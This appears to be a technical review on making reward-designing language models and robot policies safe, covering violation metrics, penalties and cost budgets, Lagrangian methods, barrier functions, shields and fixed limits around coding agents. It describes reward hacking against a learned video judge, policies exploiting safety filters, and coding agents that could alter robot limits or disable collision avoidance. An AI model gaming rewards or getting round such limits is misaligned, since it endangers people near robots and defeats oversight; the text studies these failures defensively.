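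The researchers examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best model's score by only 2.3 points. Four of the data sources included force or sound recordings, but the test did not use them, so it does not show how well a model would judge with that evidence. The panel also left out Claude Opus 5, the judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. A search depends on its judge most when choosing between good candidates, but that judge's average error nearly doubled on high-scoring policies, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people.

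Training against a judge can increase the failures that the judge scores too highly. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained a robot policy to open a drawer, using a model called Robometer to score the video. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Robometer gave most failures low scores, but wrong-drawer failures scored well above the rest because they looked like progress. Training therefore turned some of the low-scoring failures into wrong-drawer failures.

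This can happen even if the judge scores successes highest, so checking that it separates success from failure is not enough. *CriticHack* proposes running the initial policy before training, grouping its failures by type, and checking whether the judge scores one type well above the others. On a stacking task, the researchers correctly predicted which of three object placements the policy would exploit. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that placement. A team working on physical safety should treat attempts that succeed with too much force as a separate type of failure.

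### What to measure

Researchers should report task success and safety separately. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, SafeVLA-Bench, in which 38 to 56 per cent of successful attempts at one set of household tasks broke at least one safety rule. A low violation rate can also be misleading, because a robot can avoid pressing too hard by never touching anything. The most useful single figure is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without any violation.

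For each physical limit, a team should also record:

- *Peak value:* the highest force, speed or torque in each episode.
- *Tail value:* the average of the worst 1 per cent of those peaks.
- *Violation rate per episode:* the share of episodes in which the value exceeds the limit at least once.
- *Time to first violation:* the number of steps before the value first exceeds the limit.
- *Results under perturbed dynamics:* all of the above after changes to the simulated physics.

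The tail value can distinguish between policies that have the same violation rate. Suppose two scratching policies each exceed a 30-newton limit in 10 of 1,000 episodes, a violation rate of 1 per cent. If one reaches 35 newtons each time and the other reaches 3,000, their tail values are 35 and 3,000 newtons.

The time to first violation helps to show why violations happen. If they all happen at first contact, the robot is probably approaching too fast. Longer use will bring more violations if they are spread evenly through the episode. For example, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of a violation in 1,000 steps would have about a 10 per cent chance in 10,000 steps if the risk stayed constant. The analysis should also include episodes without a violation, with the time to first violation recorded as longer than the episode. Leaving them out would make a policy that rarely fails look as if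 it always fails early.

For the perturbed tests, the team should keep the policy fixed and vary friction, motor delay, contact stiffness and the position of the person's arm, first separately and then in combination. It should report the violation rate under the worst condition as well as the average. If a policy violates the limit in 1 per cent of episodes under nine conditions and in 40 per cent under the tenth, the average is only 4.9 per cent. The tenth condition could be one the robot meets in ordinary use, such as a slightly slower motor.

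## Writing safety into the objective: penalties, costs and constraints

When measurements show that a policy breaks a limit, a team can change what the policy learns to maximise. The loosest way is to ask the language model to include safety terms, as in DrEureka's safety instruction. A stricter way is for a person to set a penalty that the model cannot edit. The strictest is to keep a separate cost function with its own limit, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

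### One choice under three procedures

Suppose the scratching robot can approach the patient's arm in two ways. A fast motion earns 10 points per episode and has a 2 per cent chance of excessive contact. A slow motion earns 8 points and has a 0.1 per cent chance.

If the team asks the language model to discourage excessive contact, the model might write a penalty of 50 points per contact. On average, that takes 1 point from the fast motion and 0.05 from the slow one, leaving 9 and 7.95 points. The robot therefore learns the fast motion despite a safety term that looks substantial. The model could not have determined that 50 was too small without the two contact rates, and its next revision may change the number again.

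A person who knows the rates can work out how large the penalty $p$ has to be. The slow motion is better when

$$8 - 0.001p > 10 - 0.02p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{2}{0.019} \approx 105$$

The team sets the penalty at 200 to leave a margin, and the robot learns the slow motion. The language model then revises the rest of the reward by adding a speed bonus, which lifts the fast motion to 14 points. This raises the threshold to $6/0.019$, or about 316, so a penalty of 200 is no longer enough. The robot goes back to the fast motion, which is 20 times as likely to press too hard. A revision can also raise the threshold without adding a new term. If the model multiplied every term of the original reward by 10, the threshold would rise to about 1,053.

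A penalty that works for one task also can't be relied on to work for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others. A very high penalty isn't a safe default either, because the robot may stop doing the task, as the student project's arm nearly did on pick and place.

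With a cost budget, the team states the contact rate it will accept, say 0.5 per cent. If the robot uses the fast motion in a share $q$ of episodes, the budget requires

$$0.02q + 0.001(1-q) \le 0.005, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le \frac{0.004}{0.019} \approx 0.21$$

The fast motion earns more, so the best policy uses it as often as the budget allows, in about 21 per cent of episodes. The speed bonus does not change this share, because the share is calculated without the points.

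| Procedure | Best policy before the speed bonus | Best policy after the speed bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes a penalty of 50 | Always fast, 2% contact rate | Always fast, 2% contact rate |
| Person fixes a penalty of 200 | Always slow, 0.1% contact rate | Always fast, 2% contact rate |
| Separate cost, budget of 0.5% | Fast in 21% of episodes, 0.5% contact rate | Fast in 21% of episodes, 0.5% contact rate |

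The constraint therefore still applies after the reward changes, provided that nobody changes the cost function or the budget at the same time. It also restricts the fast motion more if that motion becomes riskier. If a revision doubled the motion's contact rate to 4 per cent, the best policy would use it in only about 10 per cent of episodes.

But because a budget limits only the average cost, this one permits five excessive contacts in 1,000 episodes, about four of them during the 210 or so fast episodes. A patient in a fast episode faces the same 2 per cent risk as with no constraint. The slow motion alone, which the penalty of 200 produced before the revision, would cause about one excessive contact in 1,000 episodes, so the constrained optimum causes about five times as many. Training will use up the whole budget if violations help the robot earn reward.

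A team could set the budget to zero, but neither motion meets it. Preventing an injury that must never happen requires something outside the training objective, such as a safety filter.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the penalty

Many algorithms for CMDPs adjust the penalty automatically during training. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual approach, the *Lagrangian method*, which rewrites the constrained problem as

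$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J_r$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_c$ its expected cost and $d$ the budget. The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the current penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. Run the current policy and measure its reward and cost.
2. Update the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
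3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost was over budget and lower it if the cost was under, using $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.
4. Repeat with the new policy and multiplier.

In the example, the multiplier should end up at about 105, the same as the penalty threshold. At that value the two motions are worth the same, so the policy loses nothing by mixing them.

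The method produces violations during training because the multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget. Proofs that the method eventually works assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that many policies may therefore break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

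Even then, the multiplier tends to overshoot. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1,000 and the policy switches at once to whichever motion is currently worth more. Below a multiplier of 105, the robot always moves fast and each update adds 15. Above 105, the robot always moves slowly and each update subtracts 4. Over a long run the robot moves fast about 21 per cent of the time, which meets the budget on average, but each policy is either at four times the budget or far below it.

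Real policies change more gradually, so the cost rises and falls in waves. Stooke and colleagues show this in a simulated robot task, where the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. If training stops while the cost is above the limit, the saved policy may break the limit too. A team should therefore measure the cost of the policy it intends to use instead of relying on the average over training.

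Rare violations make the multiplier even harder to adjust. If each update uses 100 episodes, a policy that makes contact in 2 per cent of episodes has a 13 per cent chance of making none in that batch, and the multiplier would then fall when it should rise.

Stooke and colleagues reduce the waves with a technique from industrial control. The standard update responds to the accumulated excess cost. Their update also responds to the current excess and to how quickly the cost is changing, so the penalty can rise sooner. The method greatly reduced violations in their example and improved on earlier results in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards.

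Researchers are still proposing remedies for this problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though it was tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so that a safe state cannot make up for a dangerous one. According to the paper, such a network can make the oscillations worse and can penalise safe states near hazards.

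### What a new reward does to the multiplier

The speed bonus raises the correct multiplier from 105 to 316. If training continues with the old value, the policy switches entirely to the fast motion and its contact rate rises to 2 per cent. At 15 points per update, the multiplier takes about 14 updates to reach the new value, and the constraint is not met until it does. If each update uses 1,000 episodes, the robot makes about 280 excessive contacts over those updates, compared with the 70 allowed by the budget.

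On a physical robot, those contacts would make a revision during training unacceptable, even if the final policy met the budget.

As a precaution, the team could restart with a multiplier well above the old one. If the multiplier started at 400, it would take about 21 updates to fall to 316, and during that time the robot would move slowly but cause few contacts. The team can't be sure that 400 is high enough, because the new threshold depends on the new reward. Stooke and colleagues offer a way to make tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost. This should help when a language model has multiplied all the terms by 10, but a speed bonus changes the reward's scale and also which motion it favours.

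### E2CFD: a model-written cost that works as a penalty

A language model can write the cost function as well as the reward. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe their system as the first to do this for safe reinforcement learning. The model receives the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code, then writes several candidate functions. A syntax check and a human reviewer remove bad ones. The system trains briefly with each remaining function, scores the results, and adds the functions together, giving more weight to those that scored well. The language model uses the combined function to write the next batch.

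E2CFD adds the resulting cost directly to the reward and trains an ordinary algorithm on the sum. As with any fixed penalty, a later change to the reward can outweigh this cost.

Wang and colleagues tested E2CFD on one Safety Gym task, in which a small robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. They used three random seeds and compared it with plain PPO and five established algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. With a cost limit of 10, only plain PPO and one of the five safe algorithms exceeded the limit, and E2CFD had the lowest cost. When they lowered the limit to zero, E2CFD came closest to meeting it.

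The table gives task results for PPO and four versions of E2CFD. The versions differ in how long each candidate trains before scoring and in which of two scoring functions they use. The language model wrote both functions.

| Method | Episodes reaching the goal | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time relative to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 100% | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| E2CFD, late scoring, first function | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
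| E2CFD, early scoring, first function | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
| E2CFD, late scoring, second function | 87% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| E2CFD, early scoring, second function | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

The improvement over PPO is large, but PPO ignores safety, and the table leaves out the five safe algorithms. The hazards stayed in the same places, so the experiment does not show whether the generated costs would work in a new layout. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer had to reject a function. Because the language model writes both the costs and the scoring function, the same misunderstanding could affect both.

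### Asking for a cost that is too cautious

A cost that registers only violations can register too late to prevent harm. If the scratching tool is moving quickly a few millimetres from the patient's skin, the contact force is still zero, but the robot may no longer be able to stop in time. Recordings of safe behaviour can hide this problem, because an operator who stops the robot just before each collision leaves data in which every state looks safe.

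Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, tackle this problem with PROCO, a system that learns from recordings without running the robot. They ask OpenAI's o4-mini to write a cost function stricter than the written safety rule, then check whether it flags all of 100 known violations and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe recordings. If it fails, they give the model the result and it tries again, up to ten times.

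PROCO then learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to predict the results of slightly altered actions. It adds the predicted violations to the training data so the policy can learn which states lead to violations.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, 12 on navigation and 5 on staying below a speed limit. The table gives each result without and with PROCO.

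| Algorithm | Average cost | Tasks counted as safe | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

A policy that only imitated the safe recordings had an average cost of 4.44 and was safe on none of the tasks, so safe recordings alone are not enough to produce a safe policy.

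The gain in safety came with a large loss of performance. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest-scoring recording, and FISOR with PROCO scored 0.03 or less on 6 of the 17 tasks, so the robot achieved almost nothing on those tasks. Even a policy counted as safe could break the rule on an average of 10 steps per episode, because the costs appear to be divided by 10 and any value up to 1 counts as safe.

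Xue and colleagues publish two examples of errors in the generated costs. In one task, the robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from a hazard. The model's first function set the threshold at exactly 0.3 metres, despite the instruction to be stricter, and flagged only 2 per cent of the safe recordings. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the third used 0.45 metres.

The second example involves a two-legged robot with a speed limit. The first function set its threshold 5 per cent below the limit and caught 98 of the 100 known violations. A 10 per cent margin caught 99, and the model then widened the margin to 15 per cent. The code matched the written rule, but the robot reported its speed only at the end of each step and could have been moving faster partway through. A reviewer who read only the rule and the program would probably have missed this.

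Without the checks, FISOR's average cost with PROCO rose from 0.60 to 1.45. When the researchers kept the checks but did not ask for a stricter function, it was 1.51. The average cost also depended on the language model, at 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

If all ten attempts fail, PROCO goes ahead with the best function it has, even if that function misses a known violation. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but a team with a physical robot should stop and have a person correct the function.

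### Rules that a person can check

Some safety rules depend on the order of events. For example, the scratching robot should not press until it has touched the arm gently. A cost based only on the current force cannot express this rule, because the current force does not show whether the gentle touch has already happened.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a compact notation for such rules. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", while $\neg$ means "not". The rule about pressing becomes

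$$\neg\,\text{press} \;\;\mathbf{U}\;\; \text{gentle touch}$$

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns these rules into costs. Its system, PPO-LTL, converts each rule into a small program that tracks which relevant events have happened. When the robot breaks a rule, the program outputs a cost based on the rule's importance. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalties during training.

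A rule in this form is short enough for a person to check without reading the training code, and the check is worth doing. One of the paper's examples for driving is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{intersection} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{green})$$

This formula means that whenever the car is in an intersection, the light will be green then or later. A car that drove through a red light would satisfy the rule as long as the light eventually turned green. Without the $\mathbf{F}$, the rule would require the light to be green whenever the car is in the intersection. A mistake like this is much easier to find in one line of logic than in a weighted sum of reward terms.

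The evidence that PPO-LTL makes robots safer is weaker. In the CARLA driving simulator, the stricter version had a collision rate of 0.143, against 0.262 for plain PPO and 0.233 for PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian constraint. But the standard deviations over three seeds were around 0.1, about as large as these differences. In a separate test, removing the collision rule gave a rate of 0.159, hardly worse than the full system. The results also list 154 collisions for the stricter version and 8 for plain PPO, and the paper describes another method, which had 164, as driving recklessly. The more relaxed version had 10 collisions and completed more of its route than any other method in the main comparison, though only 24 per cent.

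In a second environment, where a robot moves between coloured zones, plain PPO had the lowest rate of wall hits, at 3.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 and 4.7 per cent for the two PPO-LTL versions. Wall hits measure only part of what PPO-LTL is designed to do, because it can also follow rules about the order of zones, which plain PPO cannot. The main benefit of PPO-LTL for a reward-revision loop is that its rules are easy to inspect. PPO-LTL does not use a language model, but one could draft the rules for a person to correct.

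### Can a model that misjudges the reward write a sound cost?

One objection is that the language model has no more information about the physics when it writes a cost than when it writes a reward. The model whose spin penalty shrank at high speed could make the same mistake in a cost function. PROCO's first drafts support this objection, since the model got the safety margin wrong in both published examples.

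The reply is that a cost has a much simpler job. A reward has to guide learning and balance speed, accuracy and effort, and nobody can say whether 0.3 is the correct weight for a term without training a policy. A cost only has to decide whether a limit has been broken. For the scratching robot, it can be a single comparison:

```python
def cost(peak_force):
    return 1 if peak_force > 30 else 0
```

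A person can test this function on labelled cases before training. The cases should include forces just above and below the limit, brief spikes, successful scratches that press too hard, and sensor faults. A sensor fault exposes an error in the code above. If the sensor fails and returns "not a number", the comparison is false and the function reports no violation. Returning 0 when the force is at or below 30, and 1 otherwise, fixes this.

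A function that catches all 100 labelled violations could still miss about 3 per cent of similar ones, and it may do much worse on kinds of violation that the labelled examples leave out. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot work if the robot's observations do not contain or imply the relevant variable.

The reply is strongest for a numerical limit on something the robot measures, but an engineer can write the function for such a limit in a minute, so the language model adds little. The model is more useful for translating a long list of written rules into code, or for suggesting hazards the engineer has not considered.

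Once the cost function has passed its tests, the team can freeze it while the language model continues to revise the reward. The team should also freeze the budget and the code that calculates the peak force, since a change to either can weaken the limit even if the cost function stays the same. E2CFD loses this advantage because it rewrites the cost in every round and mixes it into the reward.

A frozen cost still covers only the hazards people had in mind when they approved it. If a revised reward teaches the robot to hold the patient's wrist and twist it, the robot may injure the patient without exceeding a limit on pressing force. After each revision, someone has to examine what the new policy does and decide whether it needs a new cost.

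## Enforcing limits outside the reward: safety filters and shields

A safety filter can stop a dangerous action while the robot is in use, which a cost function cannot do because it affects the policy only through training. With a filter, the language model may change what the policy learns to do, but a separate component decides which actions the robot carries out.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends that, in robots, power grids and other physical systems, a language model adjust goals and settings every few seconds or minutes while a fast controller with proven properties keeps the system stable. It finds that guarantees get weaker the more directly a language model controls the system.

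Du and Chan place reward writing, including Eureka, in the group with the strongest guarantees, because engineers can verify what the model has written before using it. That works for controller code, which runs on the machine as written, but not for a reward function, because the robot runs the policy that training produced, and checking the reward program doesn't verify that policy. A team therefore needs a filter even if every revision takes place before deployment.

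### A speed limit that depends on distance

A *control barrier function* measures how far a system is from breaking a limit. The filter uses it to restrict how quickly that margin can shrink. Take an arm that fetches objects and has to stay at least 0.2 metres from a person. If $d$ is the distance between them, the margin is $h = d - 0.2$. The engineers decide that the margin may shrink at a rate of at most 2 per second times its current size:

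$$\dot h \ge -2h, \quad \text{which means} \quad v \le 2\,(d - 0.2)$$

Here $v$ is the arm's approach speed, and the person is standing still. A language model now adds a speed bonus to the reward, and the retrained policy commands 1.5 metres per second at every distance.

| Distance to the person (m) | Speed the policy commands (m/s) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
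| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The new reward changes the second column but not the third. Even if the arm always moves as fast as the filter allows, its margin shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. If the arm starts at 0.5 metres, the margin falls from 30 centimetres to 4 centimetres after one second and about 5 millimetres after two.

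Du and Chan give the general form. At each control step, the filter chooses the command closest to the one the policy wanted, out of those that satisfy the condition:

$$u = \arg\min_{\hat u}\; \|\hat u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,\hat u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function ($2h$ in the example). The function $h$ is a valid barrier only if every safe state has an available command that satisfies the condition.

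### How the guarantee fails

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 5 centimetres too far. When the true distance is $d$, the filter calculates a limit of $2(d + 0.05 - 0.2)$, or $2(d - 0.15)$. The arm can therefore keep approaching until it is 0.15 metres from the person. At a true distance of 0.2 metres, where the arm should have stopped, the filter still allows 0.1 metres per second. The distances in the robot's log would never fall below 0.2 metres, because the log uses the same sensor.

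If the team knows that the sensor's error is never more than 5 centimetres, it can set the limit at 0.25 metres. The arm then stays at least 0.2 metres away, but it stops sooner than necessary whenever the sensor is accurate.

The filter also depends on the arm's ability to brake. An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second has to start braking 0.95 metres from the person, at 3 metres per second squared, to stay within the limit. If a heavy load reduces its braking to 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop and hits the person. A revised reward could cause this accident by teaching the robot to carry heavier objects, without any change to the filter.

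The margin also changes when people move. Suppose someone leans towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second when the arm is 0.3 metres away, and the margin may shrink by no more than 0.2 metres per second. The arm then has to back away at 0.3 metres per second or more. If there is a wall behind the arm, there may be no command that satisfies the condition, so designers need to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

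### Shields, reachable sets and backup controllers

A barrier works well for a limit on a measured quantity such as distance. A *shield* can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as the rule that the scratching robot must touch the arm gently before it presses. Engineers build a classical shield in four steps:

1. Turn the rule into an event-tracking program, as PPO-LTL does.
2. Combine it with a simplified model of how the environment could respond to each action.
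3. Work backwards from the violations to find the states in which the robot might be unable to avoid one.
4. While the robot runs, block any action that could lead to those states and substitute a safe one.

PPO-LTL only penalizes the robot for breaking the rule, so its policy can still press too early. A shield would block the press until the sensor had registered a gentle touch.

The third step is necessary because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of a car already too close to an obstacle to stop. It also notes that the simplified model has to be pessimistic, which makes classical shields practical only for known environments or simple rules.

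*Reachability analysis* checks a whole plan before the robot carries it out. For each step, it calculates a region containing every position the robot could reach, allowing for noise in its movements. If any region overlaps an obstacle, the system changes or rejects the plan.

A *backup controller* takes over when the main policy outputs an action that is too risky. It can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to keep the robot safe, and on a wheeled robot it may just apply the brakes. But stopping is not always safe. A two-legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-step, and a robot pressing on a patient's arm may need to withdraw its tool instead of holding it still.

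| Method | What engineers have to supply | Guarantee if all of that is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the margin, a model of how commands change it, and accurate sensing | The system stays within the limit |
| Classical shield | Formal rules and a model of every relevant response from the environment | The robot never breaks the rules |
| Reachability check | Obstacle positions, and bounds on noise and on how the robot's motion varies | The approved plan avoids the obstacles |
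| Backup controller | A controller that is safe from the current state, and a reliable test for when to switch | The robot can still recover when the policy makes a bad choice |

### Filtering a language model's plans

In Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, GPT-4o steers a small wheeled robot by writing plans of a few steps. Safety software uses 600 steps of recorded driving to calculate the regions that the robot could reach under each plan. If a region touches an obstacle, the software tries to adjust the plan. If it cannot find a safe version in time, the robot follows its last safe plan, which ends with a stop.

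The researchers report no collisions in simulations with three or five obstacles, using plans of three, five or ten steps. The robot could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, while a filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep it 0.5 metres away. The paper does not give the number of runs, so a failure rate is hard to estimate.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot detects them instantly. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds. During the slowest check, a hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 22 centimetres, more than twice the robot's clearance. Hafez and colleagues also ran the system on a real model car, using ten motion-capture cameras to track its position. The evidence that the system is safe is therefore much stronger for avoiding stationary obstacles than for working near people.

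A language model can also help configure the filter. In Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, a person describes how a simulated car should drive. The language model turns the description into a definition of safe lane position and a first estimate of the road's friction. A *safety certificate* then restricts each command so that the expected probability of staying safe over a future period remains above a target.

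In one set of simulations, the user wrongly said that an icy road was dry. The true friction coefficient was between 0.3 and 0.4, but the three language models' initial estimates averaged between 0.82 and 0.90. The car's own friction measurements brought the estimates down to about 0.35, which allowed the certificate to recover from the user's mistake. Measured safety was between 94 and 100 per cent on the first run, depending on the language model, and 100 per cent with all three on the second run, after each model had received data from the first.

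Wang and colleagues also tested the certificate without a language model, with a safety target of 90 per cent. The controller using the certificate stayed above that target even when it planned only a short distance ahead, while two competing controllers became less safe. But a 90 per cent target still allows the car to leave the safe region in one drive out of ten. The proof also assumes that the equations for the car are correct apart from the unknown friction.

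### A guarantee that holds for any reward

Reward revision would be much easier to manage if the safety guarantee did not depend on the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a result of this kind. Their system, RECREG, trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate backup policy to avoid violations. Before each step, it estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the robot takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy. It allows the action only if

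$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{proposed action, then backup policy}) < \epsilon_t$$

and uses the backup policy's action otherwise. The limits $\epsilon_t$ for the individual steps may add up to no more than the overall limit $\epsilon$. If the backup policy is safe enough from the starting state and the probability estimates are correct, the robot satisfies its rule with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The proof makes no assumption about the task policy, so it still applies after a language model rewrites the reward.

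Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier shield, in four small simulated environments. Both systems had the exact dynamics.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG safety | ProbShield safety | RECREG return | ProbShield return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
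| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

Each system fell slightly short of the requirement once, by about the size of the reported error. RECREG earned a higher return in all four environments.

A robot almost never comes with exact dynamics. RECREG can estimate them from experience, but its guarantee then requires a very large number of visits to every combination of state and action. The number grows with

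$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|$$

where $H$ is how many steps ahead the system looks, $\epsilon'$ is the accuracy it needs, and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 10 steps, an accuracy of 0.01 and only 100 states, this comes to 100 million visits per combination, before a further constant and a logarithmic factor. Some of those combinations are the dangerous ones. The estimates may work well with far less data, as they mostly did in the experiments, but the proof does not cover that case.

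This weakens the benefit for reward revision. The proof's logic does not depend on the reward, but the risk estimates, like a calibrated simulator, can become unreliable when a new reward changes where the robot goes. The experiments used grid worlds, an Atari game and Safety Gym, so they did not test contact forces on a real robot.

### Fixed limits around coding agents

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) puts fixed limits around eight real robot stations that run unattended. Coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, develop policies for jobs such as inserting a pin into a 4-millimetre hole or cutting a zip tie. The agents also write the reward, a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, based on a few minutes of recorded examples. For pin insertion, the program combines camera images with the tool's height and an estimate of force.

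The agents first build the motion limits, the success check and the reset routine, using feedback from people. The project then freezes all three, so the agents can rewrite the policy and the training code but not the limits or the definition of success. If a robot leaves its permitted region, the attempt ends as a failure and the robot resets.

A barrier slows the robot before it reaches a limit, but these motion limits take effect only after the robot has crossed them, so they must be set far enough from any real hazard for the robot to stop in time. A separate controller limits the gripper's force, so a misaligned attempt should stall harmlessly. The six joints of each arm follow position targets under a different controller, so an arm can push hard even when its gripper holds gently.

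The agents reached a success rate of 99 per cent on several difficult tasks, but a robot gets up to eight tries at each task, so this figure can include many failed contacts with the workpiece. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 44 per cent on each would be enough for 99 per cent overall, although they are not, because the policy can respond to an earlier failure. Xiao and colleagues report success, time and computing resources used, but not how often the robots reached their limits.

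ENPIRE also shows why it matters where a limit is enforced. Each agent runs commands without asking for permission and has unrestricted internet access. It works inside a sandbox, but on the same computer as the server that controls the robot. If the sandbox failed, the agent might be able to change the limits. A team running robots near people should put the limits in the motor controller or on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach.

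The team should also remove any command that bypasses the filter. In ENPIRE's simulated benchmark, the agents' programs can switch off collision avoidance, an option meant for brief, intentional contact. On a real robot, a program could switch it off at the wrong moment.

### When the filter hides a bad reward

A policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. If the filter slows every fast approach, a policy that commands 1.5 metres per second beside a person earns the same reward as one that slows down by itself, so training does not favour the slower policy.

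This dependence becomes dangerous if the filter sometimes fails. If it misses 1 in every 10,000 unsafe commands, a policy that needs 10 corrections per episode would get one unsafe command through about every 1,000 episodes. A policy that needs 400 corrections per episode would get one through about every 25 episodes. With a filter that never failed, both policies might have perfect safety records.

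Goodall and Belardinelli describe a related problem early in training, when a shield lets some unsafe actions through and the policy gets stuck proposing them because they earned high rewards. They address this by assigning a value of zero to every blocked action. This works in their proof because rewards are never negative, so no action can be worth less than zero.

A reward written by a language model often includes penalties. If these make the value of every allowed action negative, a blocked action with a value of zero looks like the best choice, and the policy learns to propose it. To prevent this, the team has to give blocked actions a lower value than any the reward can produce.

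The filter can mislead the language model as well. Its corrections may make a violent policy look safe, so the search keeps the reward that produced it. They may also slow the robot down, and a language model that sees only the slow approach in the training log might add a larger speed bonus. The policy would then command higher speeds, and the filter would intervene more often.

ENPIRE's motion limits largely avoid this problem because a violation ends the attempt and counts against the policy. Where a filter corrects commands instead, the team should log how often it acts and how much it changes each command. The team should also test every new policy in simulation with the filter off. If violations rise sharply, it should reject the reward, even if the robot performs well with the filter on.

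### Limits that get in the way of the task

A limit that suits one task can make another impossible. A robot that must stay 0.2 metres from a person cannot scratch an itch. It might instead have to keep that distance from the patient's face while obeying a force limit on the arm. If force rises in proportion to how far the tool pushes into a surface of stiffness $k$, the earlier barrier becomes

$$v \le \frac{2\,(F_{\max} - F)}{k}$$

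where $v$ is now the speed at which the tool presses in. With a limit of 30 newtons and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the robot may press in at only 6 millimetres per second when it first makes contact. Engineers can allow a higher speed by replacing the 2 with a larger number, but the force then approaches its limit more quickly and sensor delays matter more.

Uncertainty also makes a filter more restrictive. If a team allows a 1 per cent risk per episode and divides it equally over 1,000 steps, each action may carry a risk of only 0.001 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares too cautious in most cases. They subtract only the immediate risk of each step from the episode's allowance, which leaves more for riskier actions later.

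Many harms have no agreed formula. Carrying a cup of water over a laptop may be dangerous even if the robot obeys every limit on speed and force, and no sensor directly measures whether a movement frightens a patient. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) handle such hazards with a library of written rules. Their system picks the rules that seem to apply to a scene and gives them to GPT-5.5, which plans the robot's actions. A second model, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan before the robot starts.

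In one demonstration, someone asked a robot to put a roll of tape on a shelf. The original plan was to pick up the tape and place it there. With the safety rules, the robot first moved a nearby pair of scissors out of the way. A distance-based barrier might have kept the robot's hand away from the scissors, but it would not have led the robot to move them.

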